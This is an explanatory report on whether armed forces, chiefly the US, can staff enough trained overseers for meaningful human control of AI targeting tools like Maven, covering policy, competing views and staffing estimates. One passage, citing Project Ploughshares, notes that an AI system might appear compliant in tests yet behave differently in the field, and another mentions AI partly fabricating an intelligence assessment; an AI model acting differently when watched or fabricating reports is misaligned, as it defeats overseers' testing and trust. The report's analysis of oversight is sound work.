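# Whether militaries can staff enough expert overseers for meaningful human control of AI

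## What overseers of military AI do and what control requires of them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets and, in some weapons, find and strike them. Governments that field these systems commonly promise that people will stay in control. Keeping that promise depends partly on having staff who know the weapon, the law and the software well enough to tell when the AI's output is wrong, and who are on shift with enough authority to overrule it. It is unclear whether armed forces can recruit, train and keep enough of these people, and most of the public evidence comes from the United States.

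Overseers are people whose job includes judging or limiting what a military AI system does. They include weapon operators, target analysts, legal advisers, commanders, and people who test systems before militaries use them in war. A hypothetical case shows what each of them could catch.

### One target nomination

A drone films a truck parked beside a row of houses. Software compares the footage with a radio intercept from the same street, labels the truck a rocket launcher and adds it to a list with coordinates and a confidence score. That entry is a target nomination, which is a proposal by a person or a machine to attack something or someone. In the US military, the software would probably be Palantir's Maven Smart System, the military's main AI-supported program for intelligence, targeting and command.

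A targeting analyst looks at the entry first and can go back to the film. The analyst might notice that the launch tubes are drainage pipes, or that the intercept is two days old. A military lawyer then asks whether the truck is a lawful target, whether the likely harm to the people in the houses would be excessive relative to the military gain, and whether the rules of engagement for this operation allow the strike. The commander makes the decision, can refuse or delay the strike, and may know things that aren't in the file, such as that friendly troops will reach the street within the hour.

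These checks are formally separate, but they depend on one another. The lawyer normally works from the file, so if the analyst has accepted a false label, the lawyer will weigh civilian harm against the destruction of a launcher that does not exist, and the commander will receive a mistake that two people have already approved. None of them can easily catch what the software left out, such as a clinic behind the houses that it failed to mark. Both errors are forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without adequate checking, and so to accept its mistakes or miss what it fails to flag. A tester who ran the software on pictures of building sites a year earlier, and found that it mistakes pipes for launch tubes, is the overseer best placed to prevent the false label, but may never see the truck.

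### What makes control meaningful

Meaningful human control is the usual term for what overseers should provide. It means control by people who understand a system and its situation, have time to judge, and can change or stop what the system does. The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase. Governments have not agreed on a definition, and some complain that the phrase is too vague to write into law.

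A NATO research team has broken the idea into parts, which two researchers at Britain's defence laboratory, Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, set out. The person needs

- freedom to choose among the available courses of action
- some means of changing what the system does, either live or by setting limits beforehand
- time to take in the information and act on it
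- an accurate enough picture of the situation
- enough understanding of the system to judge where its information came from and how good it is
- the ability to predict how the system will behave in different circumstances.

The team treats each of these as a matter of degree. An analyst with half a minute per nomination may understand the software perfectly and still have very little control over which ones are approved. A lawyer with a whole afternoon is also badly placed if they don't know what the confidence score measures. Freedom of choice is the easiest to grant on paper, but an analyst with every right to reject a nomination may still work for a commander who expects fifty approvals a shift.

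Boardman and McNeish use the term "nominal human control" for cases where these conditions are missing and a person, present mainly to satisfy policy or to take the blame, cannot really affect the outcome. More staff would fix only some of these cases. A second analyst doubles the time available for each nomination, but does not help if both analysts lack the training to see the pipes or if the software hides its sources from them.

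### In the loop and on the loop

Officials more often describe control by where a person stands relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a person in the loop, the system cannot act until that person approves. With a person on the loop, the system acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. Engineers also call this supervisory control. The truck went through an in-the-loop process. A ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it is an on-the-loop system.

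In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Department of Defense should stop using this vocabulary. One reason is that anyone can redraw the loop. When a fighter pilot sends an uncrewed "loyal wingman" aircraft on a mission, the pilot is in the loop if the decision that counts is sending it, but on the loop at best if the decision that counts is what the aircraft does on arrival. A more serious problem is that the phrase sets no standard of quality. Someone who presses the fire button every time a red light comes on is in the loop. DiNapoli's real example is the Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as just pressing a button, near the limit of what a human can react to. Patriot missile batteries in automatic mode raise the same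 problem.

That criticism seems right, but the distinction still matters for staffing because it determines what makes the workload grow. In the loop, work rises with the number of decisions, so doubling the nominations doubles the reviews. On the loop, it rises with the number of systems each person must watch and how often they go wrong, and a system that rarely needs attention can go unwatched long before anyone notices. Boardman and McNeish list conditions in which live supervision stops being feasible, including jammed communications, very fast engagements, and more systems than there are people to supervise them. In those conditions, people have to exercise control by setting limits in advance.

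A policy change can also move a weapon from one arrangement to the other without changing its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission by itself under an operator's supervision. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. A commander short of operators could in principle relax that rule, so the number of overseers a force needs depends partly on how much it chooses to let machines do.

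### What the American rules demand

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revised a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets by itself. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can still stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Designers must build all these weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

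That wording is looser than many people suppose and does not require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, made the same point about the 2012 version. Rules for particular operations can be stricter. DiNapoli quotes an Army colonel who told reporters in 2021 that crews countering small drones had no authority to take the human out of the loop. "Appropriate" has no formal definition. Just Security recounts that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, since the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances.

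The directive is more concrete about training. The military services must certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities, doctrine and tactics well enough to exercise that judgment and follow the law of war. They must also review the training periodically, so that the people who use a system or command its use know how its autonomy works and where it falls short in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. For many autonomous weapons, three senior officials must verify before fielding that the training exists and works. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The services must still certify the operators of exempt weapons.

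The directive sets no training hours or ratio of operators to weapons, so a service can comply with a small workforce of overseers or a large one. It also excludes systems that are not weapons. It covers software that cues targets inside a semi-autonomous weapon, but seems not to cover a planning tool that gives a list of targets to people who then send an ordinary aircraft. On that reading, the analyst and the lawyer who reviewed the truck have no certification duty under this policy, whatever other rules apply to them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would presumably bring many more people under the training rules.

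The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the new text would guard against the risks of AI targeting recommendations, and whether the Pentagon's new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. DefenseScoop obtained the letter and reported on it in *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell in early September. As of early December, there seems to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued a new directive or missed the deadline, and the 2023 text remains the best public guide.

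International rules are at an earlier stage. The parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons took up autonomous weapons in 2013, and a group of government experts has met on them since 2016. The group was still discussing draft text, including definitions, in 2025, according to Just Security, which attributes the modest progress partly to disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

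### Three kinds of expertise

When a directive or treaty draft calls for "trained" people, it matters what they are trained in. Overseers draw on knowledge of the military task, such as what a launcher looks like from above, how an enemy unit moves, and what the law counts as excessive harm. They also need to know how the particular system they oversee fails, and they need some general knowledge of AI. For example, image software does worse on scenes unlike those in its training data, and a 90% confidence score doesn't necessarily mean the software is right 90% of the time.

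Task knowledge comes from years of doing the job. Knowledge of how a system fails comes from its test results and from long use, preferably with someone recording the errors. Of the three, only general knowledge of AI can be taught in a short course.

An accident that involved no AI shows the gap. On 21 August 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died. The ship had a fairly new touch-screen steering system. According to DiNapoli, its backup manual mode let other stations take over the steering unilaterally. Steering passed from the helm to a neighbouring station by accident, the crew became confused about who had it, and the ship turned into the tanker's path. The Navy's first investigation blamed the sailors, in part for knowing too little about their own systems. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator,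 found that the system's design had made their errors more likely.

A good two-day course on automation would have taught those sailors that automated systems have modes and that people lose track of them, but not that on this bridge, in this mode, another console could take over steering. The same holds for the analyst and the truck. Learning in a general course that image software makes mistakes gives the analyst no more reason to doubt this nomination than the one before it, whereas knowing that this version mistakes pipes for launch tubes does. Such knowledge also becomes outdated when a software update removes one error and introduces another, which is mostly not a problem with knowledge of a steering console.

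NSPM-11 orders an AI curriculum for the national security workforce that covers how to use AI systems under existing guidance and what current AI can and cannot do. As worded, this is mostly general knowledge. It is useful, and a force could train many people in it quickly, but the number who complete the curriculum is a poor measure of how many can overrule a particular AI system with good reason.

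No one person needs all of this expertise. A tester can list a system's known faults, and an analyst with long experience of the task can work from that list. Militaries then need fewer of the rare people who have both kinds of expertise, provided that the list reaches the analyst, stays current, and is short enough for a tired analyst to use on a night shift.

### How military careers differ

Armed forces mostly cannot recruit experienced overseers from outside, as a civilian employer would. Recruits join at the bottom, in the enlisted ranks or as junior officers, and the service fills nearly every higher post by promoting from within. An army that wants a major with ten years' experience needs to have commissioned a lieutenant ten years ago. Doctors and lawyers are the familiar exceptions, since they qualify outside and receive some credit in rank for it, but the services hire few other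 people directly into the middle ranks. Defence ministries also employ civilians and contractors on more ordinary terms, which helps with testing and engineering but much less with command, because commanders' authority comes with their rank.

Pay and authority rise with rank, so a specialist who wants more of either usually has to seek promotion, which often leads away from the specialty. Warrant officers, technical specialists who rank between enlisted personnel and commissioned officers, can spend a career in one field. The American services have begun to add warrant officer specialties in AI and robotics.

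Service members also change posts regularly. A tour, the fixed period someone spends in one post, commonly lasts two or three years in the American forces. How much this turnover hurts a unit depends on time to proficiency, which is how long someone new to a job takes to do it well without supervision. If an analyst takes a year to learn how one targeting system fails and leaves after three, the unit has a proficient analyst for two years. That period is shorter if the software changes so much that the analyst has to learn its faults again.

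## Four views on whether enough overseers can be found

American leaders mostly agree that people should make the decision to kill. President Trump told *Time* in April 2026 that a human would always make lethal decisions, as Good Morning America reported. A month earlier Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and added that AI can do in seconds what used to take hours or even days. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of military decision-making, opens with both remarks. The speed Cooper describes makes human control harder, because a process that takes seconds leaves very little time for the person who makes the final decision.

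Some people think armed forces can build a specialist corps to oversee AI, as they have done for other difficult trades. Others expect AI to produce more than any staff can check, so that approval becomes a formality. A third view is that militaries should put a small number of experts into design, testing and command, where each has more effect. A fourth is that they should restrict military AI to what qualified staff can oversee. Few people who hold these views write about staffing directly, and several hold more than one.

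### Building a specialist corps

Armed forces have often had to develop expertise that they could not simply hire. The US Department of Defense has long experience of this in nuclear weapons, nuclear propulsion, space systems, medicine and law, according to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon. IDA was studying how to strengthen another technical workforce, and observed that the department could build on existing powers and programmes, including tuition assistance and professional military education. If that is right, a service that wants overseers does not need a new personnel system, but it does need to set aside training places and posts and wait for people to gain the expertise. The lawyer who reviewed the truck in the earlier example already belongs to a specialist corps of this kind.

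The best-known proposal for AI came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an expert panel set up by Congress, which delivered its final report in 2021. The commissioners thought the government could not "recruit its way out" of its shortage of technology workers, because AI and digital skills were too scarce nationwide, so it would have to train its own. They proposed an accredited university to train them, the US Digital Service Academy, along with faster hiring and specialist recruiting offices in the agencies and military services. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair and a former deputy secretary of defense, said at an event covered by MeriTalk that academy graduates could enter the civil service at a junior grade and work their way up. A National Reserve Digital Corps, whose members would commit for five years, would serve as the reserves, he said.

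This argument is stronger than it may look, because a government that can't match a technology company's salary for a trained expert can still offer an eighteen-year-old a degree in return for years of service, which is roughly how military academies work. Its weakness is authority, since civil servants and reservists of this sort could test software and advise on it, but few of them would be in a position to refuse a strike.

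Uniformed specialists would be closer to that decision. In December 2025 the Army announced 49B, a career field for officers in AI and machine learning. A spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, promised "a dedicated cadre of in-house experts" in the U.S. Army's *Army establishes new AI, machine learning career path for officers*. Officers who transfer into the field get graduate-level training and practical experience, and the Army was considering admitting warrant officers too, according to the Association of the United States Army's *Army Creates New AI, Machine Learning Career Path*. A separate field should let these officers build a career while staying in technical work.

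The Army did not present them as overseers, though. According to Army Times' *Army stands up AI machine learning career field for officers* (2025), they are to speed up decisions, improve targeting, make logistics more efficient and help field robots. Officers who improve targeting will probably catch some of the software's mistakes. But officers who help a headquarters nominate targets faster also leave analysts with more targets waiting for review, so a force could have many AI officers and still scrutinize each target less than before.

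Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, comes closer to describing an overseer, though the paper is mainly about why the military adopts AI slowly. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who is now a researcher at the institute GovAI, recommends recruiting and keeping technically able people "not just in headquarters but as warfighters", and setting up feedback channels that reward candour. In a targeting cell, that would mean having someone on shift who can recognise a bad output and report it without harming their career. Steckler also wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight and warns against gutting them, partly because troops will only use systems they trust. This gives a service a self-interested reason to pay for overseers, in addition to any reason of principle.

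The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the military will have a corps soon. The Army began work on a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in 2025. Steckler uses this example to show how hard even modest change is for the military, and creating a new profession with its own schools, posts and promotion boards would be a much larger change.

### More output than any staff can check

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed five witnesses, including staff of Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported the witnesses' concern that human approval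 may not be enough to secure control, because AI increasingly identifies and recommends targets and leaves people less time to intervene. In a joint statement that Amnesty International USA published and that went into the hearing record, the signatories wrote that when militaries make target identification fast and routine enough, any human review "risks becoming a rubber stamp".

Two separate arguments lead to this conclusion, one about volume and one about deference.

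The argument from volume is that software can multiply nominations much faster than a service can multiply analysts. Steckler cites an official who said American targeting grew from under 100 a day to 5,000 as the military added successive kinds of AI, and no training school could expand at that rate. If a human still decides on every nomination, each decision gets less time. Feldstein (2026), one of the hearing's witnesses, had already made a related point about the war with Iran in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, arguing that AI-enabled conflict on this scale would test the limits of protecting civilians.

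The argument from deference does not depend on large numbers. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, begins with the kind of overseer people tend to imagine, someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false. Keating contrasts Petrov with an incident that CNN reported in September 2026, in which US forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake.

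Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from. The ship is an imperfect example, because CNN's sources did not explain how the analyst used AI and somebody caught the error before the boarding. But the error involved a single report about a single ship, so an overloaded staff cannot explain it.

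Staffing needs depend heavily on whether volume or deference is the bigger problem. Extra analysts help with volume but do little about deference if they all trust the same software. Just Security lists automation bias, confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs) and deskilling among the things that can erode independent judgment, particularly under pressure. Speed can make deference worse. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* describes how an intelligence assessment partly fabricated by an AI system could feed into a targeting recommendation that someone approves in seconds.

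Some of the people who make this forecast accept that military AI is useful. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), acknowledges a serious case for autonomy, since AI handles information at a speed and scale that no human team can match and so helps a force decide before its enemy does. ARI objects that bias, short decision windows and the mismatch between human and machine speed turn supervision into rubber-stamping. ARI's concession about speed makes the forecast more convincing, because if armed forces buy these systems for their speed, a commander who slows them down so that people can check the output gives up some of that advantage. ARI also argues that an operator who only scans a recommendation before approving it could satisfy the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

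One reply is that software also saves labour. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recount that with Maven, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. In principle, a force could reassign some of the people it no longer needs for such work to checking the software's output. But it might not, because needing fewer people is a reason to buy the software. Those who used to assemble target files by hand also may not know how an image classifier fails.

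### A few experts, placed early

Even if the pessimists are right about analysts, humans could still keep control if they exercise most of it elsewhere, such as in testing. A tester who discovers that the software mistakes drainage pipes for launch tubes, and gets the fault fixed, removes that error from every later target nomination, however many there are. A tester's workload grows with the number of systems and software updates, not with the number of targets as an analyst's does.

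Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, applies this view to "agentic" warfare, in which AI systems pursue a goal on their own and people at most give final approval. Its article *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* calls the human role "a core design principle" and says engineers should build systems for oversight, auditing and intervention as well as for speed. It asks whether control means anything if a person supervises a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in real time, or approves a decision by a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow. Extra supervisors would not solve either problem, so designers have to address both before the system is built.

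Commanders can also exercise control in advance. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a bill to restrict autonomous weapons that makes an exception for missile defences and other systems that intercept incoming fire. The exception reflects the fact that some threats move too fast for anyone to approve each engagement. Once lawmakers accept that, the essay argues, the remaining question is which missions need live approval and which can run under "autonomy bounded in advance by human command". A commander who sets the area, the hours and the kinds of target makes one careful decision that governs many engagements, so a force needs far fewer people who can do that well than it would need to approve every shot.

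Retired generals also tend to describe control in terms of command. David Deptula, who planned the American-led air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the key question is whether AI supports or controls the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* makes the case from doctrine, citing the Army's targeting manual, which leaves the final approval of targets and of acceptable risk to commanders.

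That does not show that a few well-placed people are enough, because the commander still relies on the analysts and lawyers who checked the file. Setting limits beforehand, which is one of the arguments for command, does reduce the number of overseers needed, but the argument from targeting doctrine assumes a full staff.

Testing has limits too, and Steckler describes several. The best object-detection software that can run on a drone's own hardware performs roughly 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions. US Marines once fooled an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Researchers on self-driving cars describe a "seesaw effect", in which fixing one fault creates others. For example, training cars on crash data produced swerves so violent that they caused more crashes. Enemies will also study a system's weaknesses and change how they behave, so a tester's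 list of faults starts to go out of date once fighting begins. Project Ploughshares adds that an AI system might appear compliant in tests but behave differently in the field, and notes that large language models already respond to cues about oversight.

Early experts are still worth having, but they have to keep coming back with fresh data from the units that use the system, and militaries may need many of them rather than "a few". They are also the hardest people to find, because a good tester needs to understand both the software and the military task.

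Setting limits early takes only a few people, but it also raises a political worry, because a few people can loosen those limits. Paul Lushenko, a scholar of military AI, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that guidelines for tools such as Maven would have to come from civilian overseers, the military's own culture and technical guardrails. Another interviewee was less willing to leave so much to the executive branch, and pointed out that officials can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a Pentagon directive without asking Congress.

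### No more AI than people can oversee

In the arguments so far, the amount of AI is fixed and determines how many overseers are needed. A military could instead limit its use of AI to what its available overseers can review. Ten qualified analysts who spend half an hour on each target nomination can review 160 in an eight-hour shift. If the software proposes a thousand, the other 840 have to wait, and the commander may not strike those targets in the meantime. Under this rule, a shortage of overseers slows the force but does not lower the quality of review.

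The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced in the House in July 2026, would work partly in this way. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon, and would make commanders verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. The first requirement is loose, because any one of the three would satisfy it. The second would do much more, because it would give analysts an independent source to check the machine's answer against, which is the obvious remedy for deference to the machine. It would also tie the number of strikes to the number of people who can still work without the software.

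In a letter to Congress that ARI published, a coalition asks for a human operator to approve each target with "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This would make something close to the definition of meaningful human control a condition for using the weapon. ARI, which rejects a ban on autonomy, has also proposed a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. That delay would prevent the fastest engagements, but it would not give anyone time to go back to the film and notice the pipes.

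Human rights organisations go further. Human Rights Watch, which sent a witness to the September hearing, proposes a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting until states have met certain conditions, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). More than 200 groups and advocates have demanded an immediate halt to AI in kill chains, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). They share the witnesses' pessimism. They reason that if a human in the loop can't prevent the harm, militaries should stop relying on one and keep AI out of the process.

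Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in orderly airspace, where there is little to confuse a sensor, but not in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. *We Shot the Wrong People* describes a firefight the platoon fought in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so Ramos gave permission to fire. The platoon hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

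The story does not obviously favour people over machines, since an experienced officer with good information got it wrong, and Ramos says that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions. Ramos still wants a person to judge the situation and answer for the result. Drawing a line of this kind could help with staffing. Soldiers and their leaders are already present in close combat, although few of them know much about AI, and a force could reserve its scarce specialists for systems that operate at a distance.

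The usual objection to all such limits is that rivals would not accept them. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told senators that the United States absolutely has to stay ahead, Good Morning America reported. The Small Wars Journal essay on bounded autonomy says that "the enemy also gets a vote", and that future battlefields may have swarms of cheap, networked weapons that act faster than a traditional chain of command. In an article discussed by Project Ploughshares, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicted that AI agents would take a force from first strike to decisive victory before a less advanced enemy understood what was happening. If anything like this is true, a force that keeps 840 nominations waiting for an analyst could lose its chance to hit the launchers on the list, and then lose its own troops. Limits may also fail just when they begin to matter,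 because Steckler expects that a war with a rival as strong as China would bring "streamlined reviews" and remove most of the barriers that now slow the adoption of AI.

There are some answers to Wang's argument about speed. Feldstein said on a Lawfare podcast that full systems like Maven will probably stay with a small group of high-capacity militaries in the near term, so in many wars the slower side would still have the better technology. Steckler notes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American strikes on Iran without bringing strategic success, which suggests that giving up some speed would matter less than Wang implies. Rivals have also agreed on one limit, since the American and Chinese leaders said in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. But that agreement covers only nuclear weapons, and Project Ploughshares finds little trust between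 the two countries and no binding agreement on military AI.

The objection seems strongest for defence against a fast attack by an equally powerful enemy, where waiting for a person could mean losing a ship. It is much weaker for a planned strike on a building in a war against a less powerful enemy. In many of those cases, a force could wait an hour for a qualified analyst even if a rival would not.

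### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how many overseers the work needs. A specialist corps is a realistic answer if the need is large but fairly stable, as it is for reactor crews or military lawyers, but a poor one if the need rises with every improvement in the software. The XVIII Airborne Corps figures fit both cases, since they could mean that a force now needs a hundredth of the staff or that each remaining person is responsible for a hundred times as much.

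The supply of experts is also in dispute. NSCAI and the Army think the services can train the experts they can't hire. That depends on whether those people stay after training, and whether they spend their time checking AI or building more of it. Placing a few experts early requires fewer hires, but the people needed are rarer. Even strict limits on use require some qualified staff, because without any, the military couldn't use the AI at all.

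Another question is whether overseers would keep their skills. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, draw on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea of *coup d'œil*, the trained commander's ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. They argue that commanders develop this intuition through practice and keep it through experience, and that AI erodes both. They also worry that if everyone relies on the same models, people will lose the variety of outlook that would let someone notice what the models miss. If they are right, a corps could be fully staffed and still be unable to overrule the machine, and commanders who set limits in advance would gradually get worse at setting them. Senators from both parties regard the matter as unsettled. A draft of the annual defence bill would have the Pentagon assess what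 AI use does to "essential warfighter skills", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Finally, people disagree about where control takes place, which affects how many overseers militaries need. If control requires a person to judge each target, militaries need many overseers or fewer targets. If it can consist of good design, honest testing and limits set by a commander, a much smaller staff might be enough. Evidence can settle part of this disagreement, such as how many of a system's errors testers find before militaries use it in war. The rest is moral. The signatories of the statement that Amnesty International USA published hold that a decision to kill must never be reduced to accepting or rejecting an AI system's recommendation, and a lower error rate would not resolve their objection.

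## How many overseers the work requires

The number of overseers a force needs depends mostly on how many items reach them each day and how long they should spend on each. There is a fair amount of public data on volume but almost none on time, and people often cite the volume figures as measures of something else.

### Targets processed, nominated and struck

Steckler's figure of 5,000 targets a day comes from an official who worked at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran the imagery side of Maven for years. According to the official, computer vision, software that labels objects in images, raised the daily number from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and Claude, Anthropic's large language model, raised it to 5,000. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* attributes the same tenfold and fivefold gains to an anonymous NGA official in *Project Maven*, a book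 by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. All three figures therefore seem to rest on one person's account. They also describe capacity, since GZERO Media (2026), reporting what Manson said, gave 1,000 and 5,000 as the number of targets the system could process in a day.

Strikes are far fewer. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day, according to Steckler. They struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That comparison is shaky, because planners can prepare opening-day targets long in advance. Manson cautioned in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the pace isn't necessarily due to AI.

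Overseers judge nominations, whose number falls somewhere between capacity and strikes. No public count seems to exist for the Iran war, but one does for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a statistical summary of the first 30 days, lists 30,542 nominated aim points, of which 25,240 reached the joint target list. An aim point is a precise spot to hit, and one building may have several. The summary's categories of aim points struck add up to about 19,900, or roughly three nominations for every two strikes. At the same ratio, overseers in the Iran war would have seen about 525 nominations a day, though software that makes nominations easier to produce could easily have pushed the number higher.

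The 2003 figures also cast doubt on the official's baseline of "fewer than 100 a day", since the coalition was hitting about 660 aim points a day without modern AI. Most of those came from missions in which aircrews attack what they or troops on the ground find in an assigned area. Excluding those missions leaves about 145 a day. The baseline probably describes deliberate work on planned targets, not everything American forces could hit.

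### Twenty people and two thousand

The claim that 20 people with Maven can do the work of 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the 2003 war's "time-critical targeting cell", which had more than 2,000 staff. The exercises began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

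The study draws on interviews and observation of one development exercise, and deliberately omits operational details. It doesn't report the number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell, so readers can't tell whether the 20 caught as many mistakes as the 2,000.

The claim has become stronger since then. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director, told a conference in May 2025 that the corps had been able to "match and even exceed" the 2003 performance, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). A year later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credited the 20 with doing the work of the 2,000, a much stronger claim than matching a benchmark in an exercise.

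The figure of 2,000 is doubtful too. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an Air Force article written during the 2003 war, describes the cell as a 25-person team. The air operations centre around it had 1,966 staff on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force summary. The 2,000 therefore probably counts the whole centre, whose staff also planned refuelling, airspace and more than 41,000 flights. The cell handled fleeting targets, and the summary lists 842 missions against them in 30 days, about 28 a day.

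Comparing only the two cells gives 20 people with Maven against 25 without it, a saving of a fifth. That comparison is biased against Maven, because the 25 relied on the rest of the centre for information and approval. But the 20 also had help, including from company engineers who worked beside them during exercises. The real saving is presumably between a fifth and 99 percent, and nobody has published enough to narrow it down.

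Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before tools like Maven, people spent about 3 percent of their time analysing data and 97 percent gathering it. If software did all the gathering, the same staff could handle about 33 times as many targets and think about each for as long as before. That would allow a tenfold rise in targets, but not a fiftyfold rise, from 100 a day to 5,000, or a hundredfold cut in staff. Cukor's percentages were offhand, but if they are roughly right, the larger gains require more people or less thought per target, unless the figures count different things.

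### From minutes to people

The basic staffing sum is

staff = (items per day × hours per review × 365) ÷ productive hours per person per year

Productive hours are the hours a person spends reviewing. If each reviewer has six productive hours a day on 219 days a year, after allowing for weekends, leave, illness, training and other duties, they supply 1,314 hours a year, or an average of 3.6 hours per calendar day. The six hours and 219 days are illustrative, as are the review times below.

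| Items per day | Time per review | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20 seconds | about 8 |
| 5,000 | 30 minutes | about 694 |
| 1,000 | 10 minutes | about 46 |

The number of overseers needed depends most on the assumed time per review. Half an hour is 90 times as long as the 20 seconds that some reviews in Gaza reportedly took, while the larger volume in the table is only five times the smaller. Longer working hours make even less difference. If every reviewer did ten productive hours a day without a day off, the number needed would fall from 694 to 250, and no service could keep that up for long. Most disagreement about how many overseers a force needs is therefore about how long a proper review takes, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't specify a time.

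The number of reviewers also depends on what counts as an item. Spending half an hour on each of the 340 daily strikes in the Iran war would take about 48 reviewers, and spending half an hour on each of the estimated 525 nominations would take about 73. A commander could have people screen all 5,000 outputs for 20 seconds each and give the full half hour only to those that somebody intends to strike, which would take about 80 reviewers in total. This seems a sensible compromise, because wrongly discarding an output in the quick screen usually means missing a launcher, while an output wrongly kept still gets a full review.

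All of these estimates assume one reviewer per item, but an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each reviewed the truck in the earlier example. If three people each spent half an hour on every item, reviewing 5,000 items a day would take about 2,080 staff, close to the size of the entire 2003 air operations centre. Reviewing everything this carefully could use up all the labour that Maven is supposed to have saved.

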